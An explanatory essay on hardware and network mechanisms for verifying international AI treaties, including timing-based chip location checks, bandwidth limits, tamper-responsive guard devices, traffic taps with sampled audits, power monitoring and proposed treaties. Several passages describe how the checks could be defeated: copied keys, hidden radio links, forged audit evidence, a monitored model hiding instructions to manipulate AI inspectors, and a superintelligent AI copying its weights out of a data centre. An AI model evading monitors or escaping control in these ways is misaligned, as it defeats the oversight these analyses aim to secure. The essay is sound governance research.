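After Iraq, nuclear inspectors could add a new check, wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, without anyone rebuilding a reactor. Some proposals for AI would put the check inside the chips or right beside them. Changing such a check may mean changing equipment in data centres worldwide, which would be slow. Scher and Thiergart's appendix gives this slowness as a reason why checks designed now would fail. How strong a reason it is depends on how much of each check is in hardware and whether a cleverer opponent could defeat that part.

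### Measuring distance with light

Location attestation lets a chip prove roughly where it is. The chip holds a private key, and the verifier runs landmark servers at known places.

1. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, enough for a round trip to a point 150 km away. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most 150 × t km away. For example, if a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds.

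A cheater can delay a reply but cannot speed it up beyond this limit, and nobody can prepare the signature before the random number arrives. A superintelligence would do no better, because its signals travel no faster. Each landmark places the chip inside a circle, which congestion and indirect routes can only enlarge. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this overlap to rule out false locations.

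Verifiers can lose this guarantee by asking for more precision. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and internet routes are rarely straight, so a verifier might assume that a reply in 4 milliseconds came from within 200 km. But a cheater with a private, direct fibre could send it from 400 km away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the method, warns about such fibre and estimates the method's precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but often not enough to distinguish neighbouring buildings.

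### A copied key

The distance bound applies to whatever device holds the key. Someone who copies the key out of a chip can leave the copy on a cheap computer at the approved site and move the chip anywhere. The landmark will keep receiving prompt, valid replies.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its chips' security features to resist advanced physical attacks. They suggest that an attacker might extract keys with focused ion beams or laser microscopes. Scher and Thiergart also thought existing chips were probably insecure against the most capable states. A cheater who takes over a landmark server doesn't need these keys, because the server can report a false time.

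Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip. On 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time.

This removes the key but weakens the distance bound. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the verifier has to subtract the expected computing time. A cheater who makes the program 1% faster therefore gains 29 milliseconds, enough to hide more than 4,000 km of distance. The method also fails if someone can simulate the chip quickly enough. Tee and Happel say that testers would have to attack the method repeatedly before anyone could rely on it, and suggest holding unseen versions of the program in reserve. Its security would then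 depend on keeping those versions secret and on the opponent's ability.

### From prototype to legislation

Engineers have built a rudimentary version of the timing check for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) say the check could be working within about a year. They estimate that the chip's software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The check doesn't work on a chip that is in transit or switched off.

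*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that timing checks backed by physical inspections are the most feasible option. It expects these checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that Nvidia's existing attestation service confirms a chip's software but not its location. It proposes an additional chip that would act against a device outside its permitted area, whereas most schemes only report the device.

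American legislators want location checks to stop chip smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*), and a House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the government up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Timing checks are only one of the permitted mechanisms. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that another, "periodic" inspection, might give smugglers time to move the evidence.

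The American chip industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the act. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

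A law against smuggling would test the method on real chips, but mostly against opponents weaker than a state. It would also leave open who should run the landmarks. Nvidia's version uses its own servers, which a rival government is unlikely to accept as neutral. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes Nvidia's opposition to such measures to worry about losing foreign customers' trust. The Chinese government opposes them too.

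### Limiting the data that leaves a group of chips

A chip's location doesn't reveal what it computes. Another check restricts the links between chips, because training a large model takes far more communication than answering users does. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and must regularly combine their gradients, the corrections they calculate for the model's weights. To answer users, a group of chips that holds the whole model only has to take in questions and send out text.

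Scher and Thiergart work through an example with groups, or pods, of 128 H100 chips and Meta's model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights.

- *Training.* There is one gradient for each weight, and each takes 2 bytes, so a pod sends 810 gigabytes after every batch of text and receives as much. A batch takes 6.2 seconds, so the link has to carry about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.
- *Answering users.* A pod reads about 40,000 tokens, or word fragments, a second. At 17 bits each, that comes to 85 kilobytes a second. The pod writes its answers more slowly, so they need even less.

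The first figure is about 1.5 million times the second. But researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. In one experiment, separate groups of chips trained copies of a small model for 500 steps before combining their results. In another, researchers compressed gradients by a factor of 117. Scher and Thiergart assume each method cuts communication a hundredfold and multiply the two reductions, which they admit is rough. Training would then need 13.1 megabytes a second.

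One proposed bandwidth limit is 125 kilobytes a second. This is enough for users' text but makes even training methods that transfer less data about 100 times slower. A cheater could instead give each pod a few layers of one huge model and pass intermediate results from pod to pod. With 128 pods and another hundredfold compression, they would process 1,250 tokens a second, about 2,000 times slower than Meta trained Llama. Inspectors could check the limit by examining the networking equipment and its switches, without seeing any code or weights.

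Even a superintelligence cannot send more data through a link than the link can carry, but no law of physics sets how much data training needs to send. Researchers have perhaps reduced that amount 10,000-fold. Another hundredfold reduction would cancel the slowdown that the limit causes, and a superintelligence might well find one. The verifier could respond by lowering the limit, since text compresses well too. At one bit per token, users would need only 5 kilobytes a second, so the verifier could lower the limit by a factor of 25 at most.

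Pods might also be able to train a model together by using the fast link. Loading Llama into a pod at 125 kilobytes a second would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would open the fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A pod could carry out nearly 28,000 training steps between openings, then combine its results with those of other pods at the next one. The training might not work, because the experiment used only 500 steps, but it would still be safer to open the link only for incoming data.

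A developer could also get around the limit without using the link, by connecting pods with hidden radios. Researchers have trained a model with a billion weights over connections of 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone. Inspectors might therefore have to enclose each pod in a metal cage to block radio signals. A developer could also spend most of its computing on having one model write text to train another, which would look like answering users to anyone watching the link.

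The limit would also slow a superintelligent AI that tried to copy itself out of the data centre. Copying Llama's full weights out of a pod would take 75 days. If the AI could compress them to one bit per weight, which Scher and Thiergart consider feasible, copying them would take less than five. If guards noticed the copying, they might have time to act.

### A guard beside each chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would protect keys and enforce many rules with one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a "guarantee processor". The processor can sign a statement that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the exact figure.

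A sealed enclosure surrounds the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If its sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. The tamper-response circuits are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that different parties could make the processor and the enclosure. Two rivals might each build one, so that neither has to rely entirely on the other's factory.

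The rules are in the processor's software. The parties could agree to let the chip's owner change them, or to require signatures from a quorum of states, which the device would check. If a change needed signatures from any three of five states, three could impose a rule on the other two. If all five had to sign, one cheater could block an urgent repair. The parties could reduce this problem by requiring fewer signatures for repairs than for new rules, but they would have to agree on what counts as a repair.

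The design can also require regular updates, for example every three months, and stop the AI chip if one doesn't arrive. This would keep old flaws from remaining in use, but anyone who could block the updates could shut the chips down. A forged update could change the rules on every chip, so hash-based signatures would again be a sensible choice.

FlexHEGs are still mostly a design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called them conceptual, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) reported that full governance through the chip itself was not yet available for most hardware. Baker and colleagues list some of what is missing, including tamper-proof enclosures for servers and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. They expect states to be able to get around checks on or beside the chip until researchers make substantial progress on such problems.

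The enclosure is the part I would trust least against a superintelligence. The suspected state owns the device, can practise on many copies in private, and needs to find only one way to open it that the sensors don't detect. No known law of physics guarantees detection.

| | Location attestation | Data limits | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rests on physics | Signals cannot outrun light | A link cannot exceed its capacity | Very little, though nobody can copy a key after the device fully erases it |
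| Rests on engineering or secrecy | Nobody copies the key or takes over a landmark | Nobody adds a hidden link, and training still needs far more data than answering users | The sensors notice every attack, and no maker has planted a flaw |
| Software can update | Timing thresholds and the signing program | Limits and opening times, if the equipment is programmable | Rules, quorums and most of the processor's program |
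| Fixed in hardware | The store that protects the key | The link's top speed | The enclosure, its sensors and the circuits that check the first signature |

### How long replacement takes

These parts have very different lead times. A timing check for existing chips mainly needs a software update and a network of servers. Scher and Thiergart thought that equipment for limiting data could be ready in under two years, and inspectors could impose a crude version sooner by having operators unplug cables.

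New chips take the longest. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chips with much better security were at least two years away, including time for testing and for rivals to confirm that the chips had no backdoors. Even with a finished design, a factory needs several months to make and package an advanced chip. It would then take more than a year for the new chips to make up most of the world's stock.

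A retrofit avoids some of this. Scher and Thiergart allowed one to two years to develop a FlexHEG for existing chips and about a year to manufacture and install it. The secure processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so factories could produce it faster. But installers need physical access to every chip, so they can't retrofit chips they can't find. AI might shorten the design work considerably, but it would speed up manufacturing and installation less.

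The share of AI chips that have the mechanism can also make progress look better than it is. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip has the mechanism. That share would reach half after one year, three-quarters after two and 94% after four, but all the original chips without the mechanism would still exist. If algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, those chips could do nine times as much after two years. A verification regime would have to retrofit, monitor or scrap them.

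### Early or obsolete

Because of these delays, Scher and Thiergart list FlexHEGs among the mechanisms that developers must start early, and the FlexHEG designers want work to begin as soon as possible. The appendix argues instead that the delays would leave the hardware out of date when superintelligence arrived.

Which conclusion is right depends on what the slow hardware has to do. A circuit that limits a link to 125 kilobytes a second will still do so against a cleverer attacker, although the limit may need to change. An enclosure built to detect the drills and lasers of 2026 may fail against a tool invented in 2029. The premise about slow hardware is therefore a strong argument against enclosures and stored keys, but a much weaker one against timing checks and data limits.

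An early start would be worthwhile only if designers kept the permanent hardware small and had it rely on physical limits wherever possible. They would put thresholds, rules and cryptographic methods in software, and leave spare memory for longer signatures and reserve keys. Each device would need its own key, so that opening one device would not expose the keys of the others. The guard should also be a separate module, so that technicians could replace it without discarding an expensive AI chip.

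The verifier would also need a way to discover that an enclosure no longer works. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing chips at random and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy or similar office. An owner with a copied key could still respond to a landmark, but couldn't produce the missing chip. These checks needn't disrupt a data centre much, because one study found that operators already replace about 0.45% of such chips each year. Inspectors could open some of the returned devices to look for signs of tampering.

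An attacker who could open an enclosure without leaving a trace would still defeat this test. The parties could make that harder by guarding the racks jointly, so that the attacker would also need time alone with the chip.

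## Monitoring that can be added to existing data centres

If both sides guard the racks anyway, they may not need to alter the chips or the rest of the machines. They could instead record what passes through the cables and check samples of the record afterwards. Engineers who take this approach aim for a system that works soon against today's states and that the parties can change later, without trying to anticipate superintelligence.

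MIRI, which published the appendix on futility, also published a detailed plan of this kind, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The paper describes a system for monitoring AI chips that are already running. Its parts should already be on sale, deployment should take weeks or months, and the whole system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to point out mistakes.

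Cankaya wants evidence that identifies each run of a model, which is much more detailed than a count of chip-hours. A treaty might ban the use of AI for covert propaganda, or require models to reason in text that people can read, and inspectors could learn little about compliance with either rule from the total amount of computing. The hardest violation to catch would be an approved model doing forbidden work, since the chips and the model would both look normal.

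### From a user's question to an audit

The system depends on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. In Cankaya's plan, a group of AI chips can communicate with the outside only through tapped cables.

1. The question arrives over a tapped cable and the answer leaves over the same one, mixed with file transfers and other users' traffic.
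2. The tap computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each batch of traffic. It does not interpret the contents.
3. The hashes go to both the operator and the verifier and commit the operator to that traffic, which itself stays in the building.
4. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
5. The operator keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, along with a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.

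The verifier can challenge any of these hashes later, even years later if the records still exist.

1. The verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed computing room inside the data centre.
2. The operator supplies the matching traffic. If anything is missing or altered, it fails the audit.
3. Computers in the room reassemble the question and the answer, then run the declared model again on the same question.
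4. If the answer matches the record, software checks whether the treaty allowed this model and this use.
5. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short answer in a fixed format comes out, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

The verifier learns whether the sample passed, but not what the user asked. Cankaya would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs if they became fast enough.

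Re-running the model has to give exactly the same answer, despite the small rounding differences that AI chips produce. Cankaya argues that the operator can ensure this by recording a few facts, including the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips shared the work, and how many requests they processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay for a model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

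Training is harder to monitor this way because most of its traffic runs over much faster links between the chips. The verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or find a way to sample those links.

### No chip that both sides must trust

Cankaya advises the field to stop trying to build complex chips that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change is nearly impossible to see, even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

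The parts that both sides must inspect therefore contain no digital logic. One is a fibre splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. An inspector can check it under a microscope. Another is a one-way link, with a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other.

Splitters let each side check equipment that it doesn't trust. The verifier supplies the tap, so the operator will worry that it leaks secrets. A splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal sent to the verifier, which the operator can compare with its own hashes. The tap might still hide a message in the timing or colour of the light, so the operator's equipment receives the signal and retransmits it. The verifier will then worry that the operator has changed the hashes, so another splitter returns the retransmitted signal to the verifier's device,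 which compares it with the original.

The sealed room holds at least three small groups of computers from different suppliers. The operator trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third country trusts a third. Every group receives the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless their outputs match. Each party still has to trust its own computers, and a chip fast enough to run a large model is too complicated to trust fully. Cankaya therefore pairs the fast chip with a small, simple machine that is the trusted component. The simple machine sends the chip the question but not the recorded answer, so that a sabotaged chip can't see what it would have to fake, and then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one.

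This arrangement is stronger than a single trusted device, but three computers can share a weakness. In July, two separate Lean checkers wrongly accepted the same malicious proof. The parties also need to limit the number of disagreements, because a verifier's machine could use deliberate disagreements to send a signal out of the room, one bit at a time.

Nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya draws on *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which gives a schematic design for the tap. Open questions include how to install the taps securely and how to power them. The system also needs filters that remove hidden messages from ordinary traffic. Researchers have built these with a programmable switch, but not yet in fixed circuits.

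People have to protect all of this equipment. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre and everything they touch, with random inspections of the parts. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Cameras, sensors and resident guards would have to cover the time between visits.

Sensors and jamming equipment would also limit hidden communication by radio or through power lines. Cankaya aims to keep it below about a kilobit a second, which is much easier than eliminating it. At that speed, copying out Meta's Llama model would take about 13 years, even compressed to one bit per weight. But the same rate could carry nearly 60 word fragments of text a second, about as fast as a chatbot writes. The limit would therefore do much more to stop a model from escaping than to stop someone from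 using it secretly. The sealed room needs stricter protection, because the verifier's own computers handle the operator's secrets there.

### What the parties can change later

The taps are deliberately unprogrammable. They do one simple job in fixed circuits, so a hacker has almost nothing to attack through software. The complicated work happens in the sealed room, where the parties can change the audit software, the list of approved models, the forbidden uses and the share of workloads they sample, all without touching the taps. But changing which cables the taps cover, or the circuit that computes the hashes, would mean sending technicians back into every data centre.

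The appendix treats time as an advantage for the attacker, who improves while the hardware stays the same. Stored records let the verifier benefit from time too, because if better audit software is available in 2029, the verifier can run it on traffic from 2027. Anyone who cheats in 2027 therefore has to leave records that will pass audits by later methods as well as current ones.

The operator has some power to prevent this. In Cankaya's design, a simple machine can check that both parties have signed a program before the room runs it, so a cheating state could refuse to sign the program that would expose it, on the pretext that the program might leak secrets. New software also can't find traffic that never passed through a tap.

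Some of the new software would be AI, because deciding whether an answer helped a propaganda campaign takes judgment. Cankaya expects AI inspectors to make many such decisions. They would read text written by the models they monitor, and a hostile model could hide instructions in that text to manipulate them. The fixed answer format limits what a manipulated inspector could reveal, but the inspector could still approve a violation. Cankaya leaves open whether inspectors will improve as fast as the systems they inspect.

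### The price of being caught

Cankaya does not expect the system to stop every attack. A state that has signed an agreement and means to cheat wants to stay hidden. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell call this kind of cheater a covert adversary. Such a state has reason to comply if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, is greater than the gain from cheating. Suppose secret work would bring a state $10 billion, and exposure would cost it $50 billion in sanctions and lost cooperation. Any chance of detection above 20% should then deter it.

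Random audits can detect cheating with a probability much higher than 20%. Suppose the state runs 5 million workloads in a month, of which 5,000 are illicit, and the verifier audits a random 0.1%. Each illicit workload has a 0.999 chance of escaping audit, so the chance that the verifier audits at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The expected cost of cheating is then nearly $50 billion, so the state should comply.

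This calculation, like Cankaya's formula, assumes that an audit always recognises an illicit workload. Suppose instead that the state has superhuman help and can forge evidence that passes 99.9% of audits. The verifier then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of auditing a given illicit workload, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting the forgery if it does. The chance of catching at least one of the 5,000 falls to about 0.5%. The expected cost of cheating falls to only $0.25 billion, which makes cheating worthwhile. The verifier would have to audit every workload to bring the chance of catching one back to 99.3%.

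Even that may be too optimistic, because it treats every audit as an independent chance to spot the forgery. A software flaw that works once will often work every time, in which case more sampling doesn't help. Doubt about whether the trick will work on the real system might still deter the state. If it is 75% sure, it faces a 25% risk of exposure and should refrain, but if it is 90% sure, it should go ahead. Cankaya points out that attackers can practise on replicas in private, and a superintelligence would presumably learn more from each rehearsal. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of the checks secret, which would make rehearsal less reliable, though an operator may refuse to run software it can't read.

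Superhuman skill would not change other parts of the calculation. If the verifier's random numbers are unpredictable, the cheater can't choose which workloads are sampled, so it has to prepare convincing evidence for all 5,000. It also can't substitute other traffic while the hash function remains secure. Later audits could still catch the cheater. If new software can detect half of the forgeries, re-examining the same 0.1% sample would have about a 92% chance of exposing at least one.

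Better algorithms would help the cheater even if its forgeries were poor. If the number of illicit workloads it needs falls by a factor of three each year, 5,000 become about 185 after three years. Perfect audits of 0.1% of workloads would then have only a 17% chance of detecting the cheating, too low to deter the state in this example. The verifier could restore the original odds by auditing 2.7% of workloads.

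The penalty for being caught and the gain from cheating could change even more than the odds of detection. A state that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance has an enormous amount to gain, and may believe nobody will be able to punish it afterwards. Deterrence could then fail even if detection were nearly certain. For a superintelligent AI acting for itself, the main penalty would probably be getting shut down.

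The verifier can reduce the gain by checking a model before anyone uses it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report by Ben Harack and colleagues, describes a data centre that encrypts each new model with two keys, one held by the operator and one by the verifier. The operator can use the model only after the verifier has checked it and released its key. This would deal with Daley's worry that inspectors might discover a banned training run too late. But the encryption depends on security features in the chips or on guard devices like FlexHEGs, so it shares their weaknesses.

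The size of the industry also makes audits harder to interpret. By Cankaya's figures, 3,000 clean audits give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of workloads break the rules, however many workloads there are. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day. 0.1% of those is 17 million, which may be far too many to overlook. Cankaya lists how much secret computing would matter as an open question.

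Honest operators will sometimes fail audits too. If the verifier audited 17 million requests a day and one audit in a million failed from a hardware fault, it would have 17 failures a day to explain. A cheater could blame its own failures on the same faults. If the verifier treated every failure as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the normal error rate first and agree on how to investigate failures. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from requests for clarification to focused investigations, then more intrusive checks, and finally temporary shutdowns and partial penalties.

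### Measuring a chip's electricity

Taps capture only traffic, but a sensor on a chip's power cable can measure from outside how much current the chip draws as it works. A verifier could collect these measurements during training and during permitted work, then use them to teach a program to tell the two apart. Earlier experiments did this with 97% or 98% accuracy, but in one of them detection fell to 43% for a type of disguised training that was missing from the measurements used to teach the program.

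Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of cheating because the verifier records permitted work and treats anything that looks different as suspicious. Kimpson clamped a coil around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The permitted activities were reading prompts, writing answers and idling. A program learned their patterns from five-second windows of the recording. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold at the level that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of writing answers and idling.

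Kimpson then gave the program recordings of ordinary training and of training disguised in five ways. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The chip was active for only about half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence of how often a busy data centre would set off the alarm.

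The method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm sounded during 99.97% of idle time. An inspector would notice at once that this monitor was useless. In another test, idle recordings were used to set the threshold, but the program had not learned from them. They were so unlike the recordings it had learned from that the threshold rose above the level of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would have thought it was working. An operator could deliberately cause the same failure by training a model while the inspectors make their recording.

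Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to control the recording and afterwards test the monitor on training they know about. A test with ordinary training would have exposed the monitor with the wrong threshold, which flagged only 0.17% of it. But in one of the corrupted set-ups, the monitor still flagged nearly all ordinary training while missing a disguised version, so inspectors would have to test it with training that is as well hidden as the training they hope to catch.

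The experiment covered only one chip, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The scores also overlapped slightly. The program rated the unfamiliarity of permitted work between 0.39 and 0.68, and that of training, disguised or not, between 0.66 and 0.71. A superintelligence might be able to make training score like permitted work by adjusting the rhythm of the calculations, since no known law of physics requires the two to draw current in different patterns.

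An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, and non-AI work set off the monitor almost continuously. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, which is how nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly.

### Six layers and a neutral data centre

If the verifier has both taps and current sensors, a state would have to defeat both. Baker and colleagues extend this idea to six largely independent layers. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

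They count something as a layer only if it can show that declared work took place as described, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A single layer may therefore combine several methods. For instance, the taps must be combined with checks that track chips from the factory, because a tap can't reveal an undeclared data centre.

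The layers differ in how easily the parties can repair them. Baker and colleagues note that most flaws in a finished chip are impossible to patch. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors are separate devices that can be designed mainly for security, but they give less precise results because they observe the chip from outside. Monitoring that relies on people is available soonest, but nobody knows how reliably it would expose a small, loyal and closely watched team.

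The Oxford report considers producing trustworthy records with either the security features already present in leading AI chips or new networking equipment that commits to all traffic, much like Cankaya's taps. Both sides would then test the underlying data in a neutral data centre that they build and guard together. The tests need computers that both sides can trust, a requirement Cankaya tries to avoid by having each party bring its own. Cankaya also keeps the confidential data in the building where it originated, whereas the Oxford plan sends it to the neutral site in encrypted form.

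Harack and colleagues base their conclusions on four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. These assumptions make verification harder, but none of them concerns an attacker who uses advanced AI to break the checks.

| Proposal | Adversary | Role of advanced AI | Readiness |
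|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Rival states with the best hackers in the world, who want to stay hidden | May help the attackers, and also inspects records | Most parts exist, but nobody has tested the whole |
| Baker and colleagues | States that may be extremely capable and are determined to hide violations | May replace staff who could report cheating, and may also carry out audits | People-based layers could start soon, while states could probably get around the technical ones until research advances |
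| *Verification for International AI Governance* | States that use AI for secret purposes and can scatter their training | Rapid progress makes each chip more capable | Separate devices might take several months, and rules for data centres could become verifiable within five years of serious effort |

Only Cankaya's threat model explicitly mentions attackers with AI assistance, and even there the attacker is a state that fears exposure. The readiness estimates therefore cover when these systems might work against governments, but not how long they would withstand a superintelligence.

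Even a state with excellent hackers has to stop its engineers from revealing a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink such teams, leaving fewer people who might report a violation. They suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse illicit tasks and report them. A cheating state could remove that training, but it would need people to do so, and one of them might report it.

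## Agreements that verify while superintelligence is kept from being built

States could avoid having to catch a superintelligent cheater by preventing anyone from building a superintelligence. As long as such an agreement works, there is no superintelligence to defeat its checks. The agreement is fragile for the same reason, because one undetected failure could produce a superintelligence capable of defeating them.

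Two organisations have worked out this idea in detail. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty that would stop AI from becoming more capable until it is safe to continue, which might take decades. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this year-by-year scenario, the United States and China let AI improve to about the level of the best humans, then hold it there while they learn how to make stronger AI safe.

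### MIRI's draft treaty

One of the draft's four authors is Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the appendix that calls robust verification "likely futile". The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model:

- Below 10²² operations, they need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must report their code, data and planned number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors on site both have to approve, and an international technical body can pause the run.
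- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal. Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10²³.

These limits are strict enough that nobody could legally train another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train by MIRI's figures. People could keep using DeepSeek-R1 itself.

Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored data centre. If an H100 carries out 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed for typical training, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the first threshold and four years to reach the second. A cheater who wanted to train faster would have to hide a much larger group of chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers.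 New chips are easier to track, because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that TSMC needs. Chip plants would have to accept monitors or close.

Limits on chips would not be enough, since better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The treaty therefore restricts research into training methods that need less computation, training spread across distant sites, more efficient chips and new ways of making them. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, few enough for inspectors to interview. Inspectors would also examine the methods used in approved training runs, where an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest illegal research.

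An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by unanimous decision. The technical body would test new models and revise the thresholds as it learned more. According to MIRI's summary, its director could change a key threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would need the council's approval after 30 days. Because either member could veto the change, a state that was secretly benefiting from a loose threshold could block a tighter one. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch narrow cyber or military attacks.

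MIRI wants the treaty in force before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control how everyone uses AI as well as how they train it, which would take more invasive checks than the draft contains. In 2025, MIRI judged the draft technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it then, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it. The treaty is meant to halt AI development before AI can automate AI research, and laboratories have since come much closer to that point.

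### Plan A

The scenario assumes that American leaders choose wisely and that everyone else behaves as they normally would. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the plan roughly as follows:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones.
2. They move almost all of these chips into data centres that the other side can audit, with monitoring equipment that engineers could have ready in one to two years.
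3. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate.
4. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling at about the level of top human experts. They put millions to billions of copies to work, many of them on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.
5. Around 2040, once they are very confident that AI is trustworthy, they give it the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to set everyday policy.

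Superintelligence comes only after this handover. It follows quickly in the scenario, but Alexander would wait until 2100 if the trusted AIs needed that long to be sure it was safe.

During the pause, the governments don't have to trust their expert-level AIs completely. The AIs run in guarded data centres with links so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor each one and report anything suspicious to people, while testers keep looking for ways the AIs could escape. Alexander writes, "None of these mechanisms would work to control a true superintelligence."

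The ceiling also does not remove one of the appendix's threats, a state that directs 100,000 expert-level AIs against a single target. MIRI's treaty is meant to stop AI before that level, but Plan A calls for far more than 100,000 such AIs. They would work in audited data centres, where a state couldn't easily set them to attack the monitoring without its rival noticing, but this safeguard does not cover a data centre the rival has never found.

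### The hidden 1.5%

Most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, estimate that about 99% of AI computing is in large sites that states could declare. They say that monitoring hardware might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Inspectors would trace other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The project calculates that a state training the most dangerous AI it could on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

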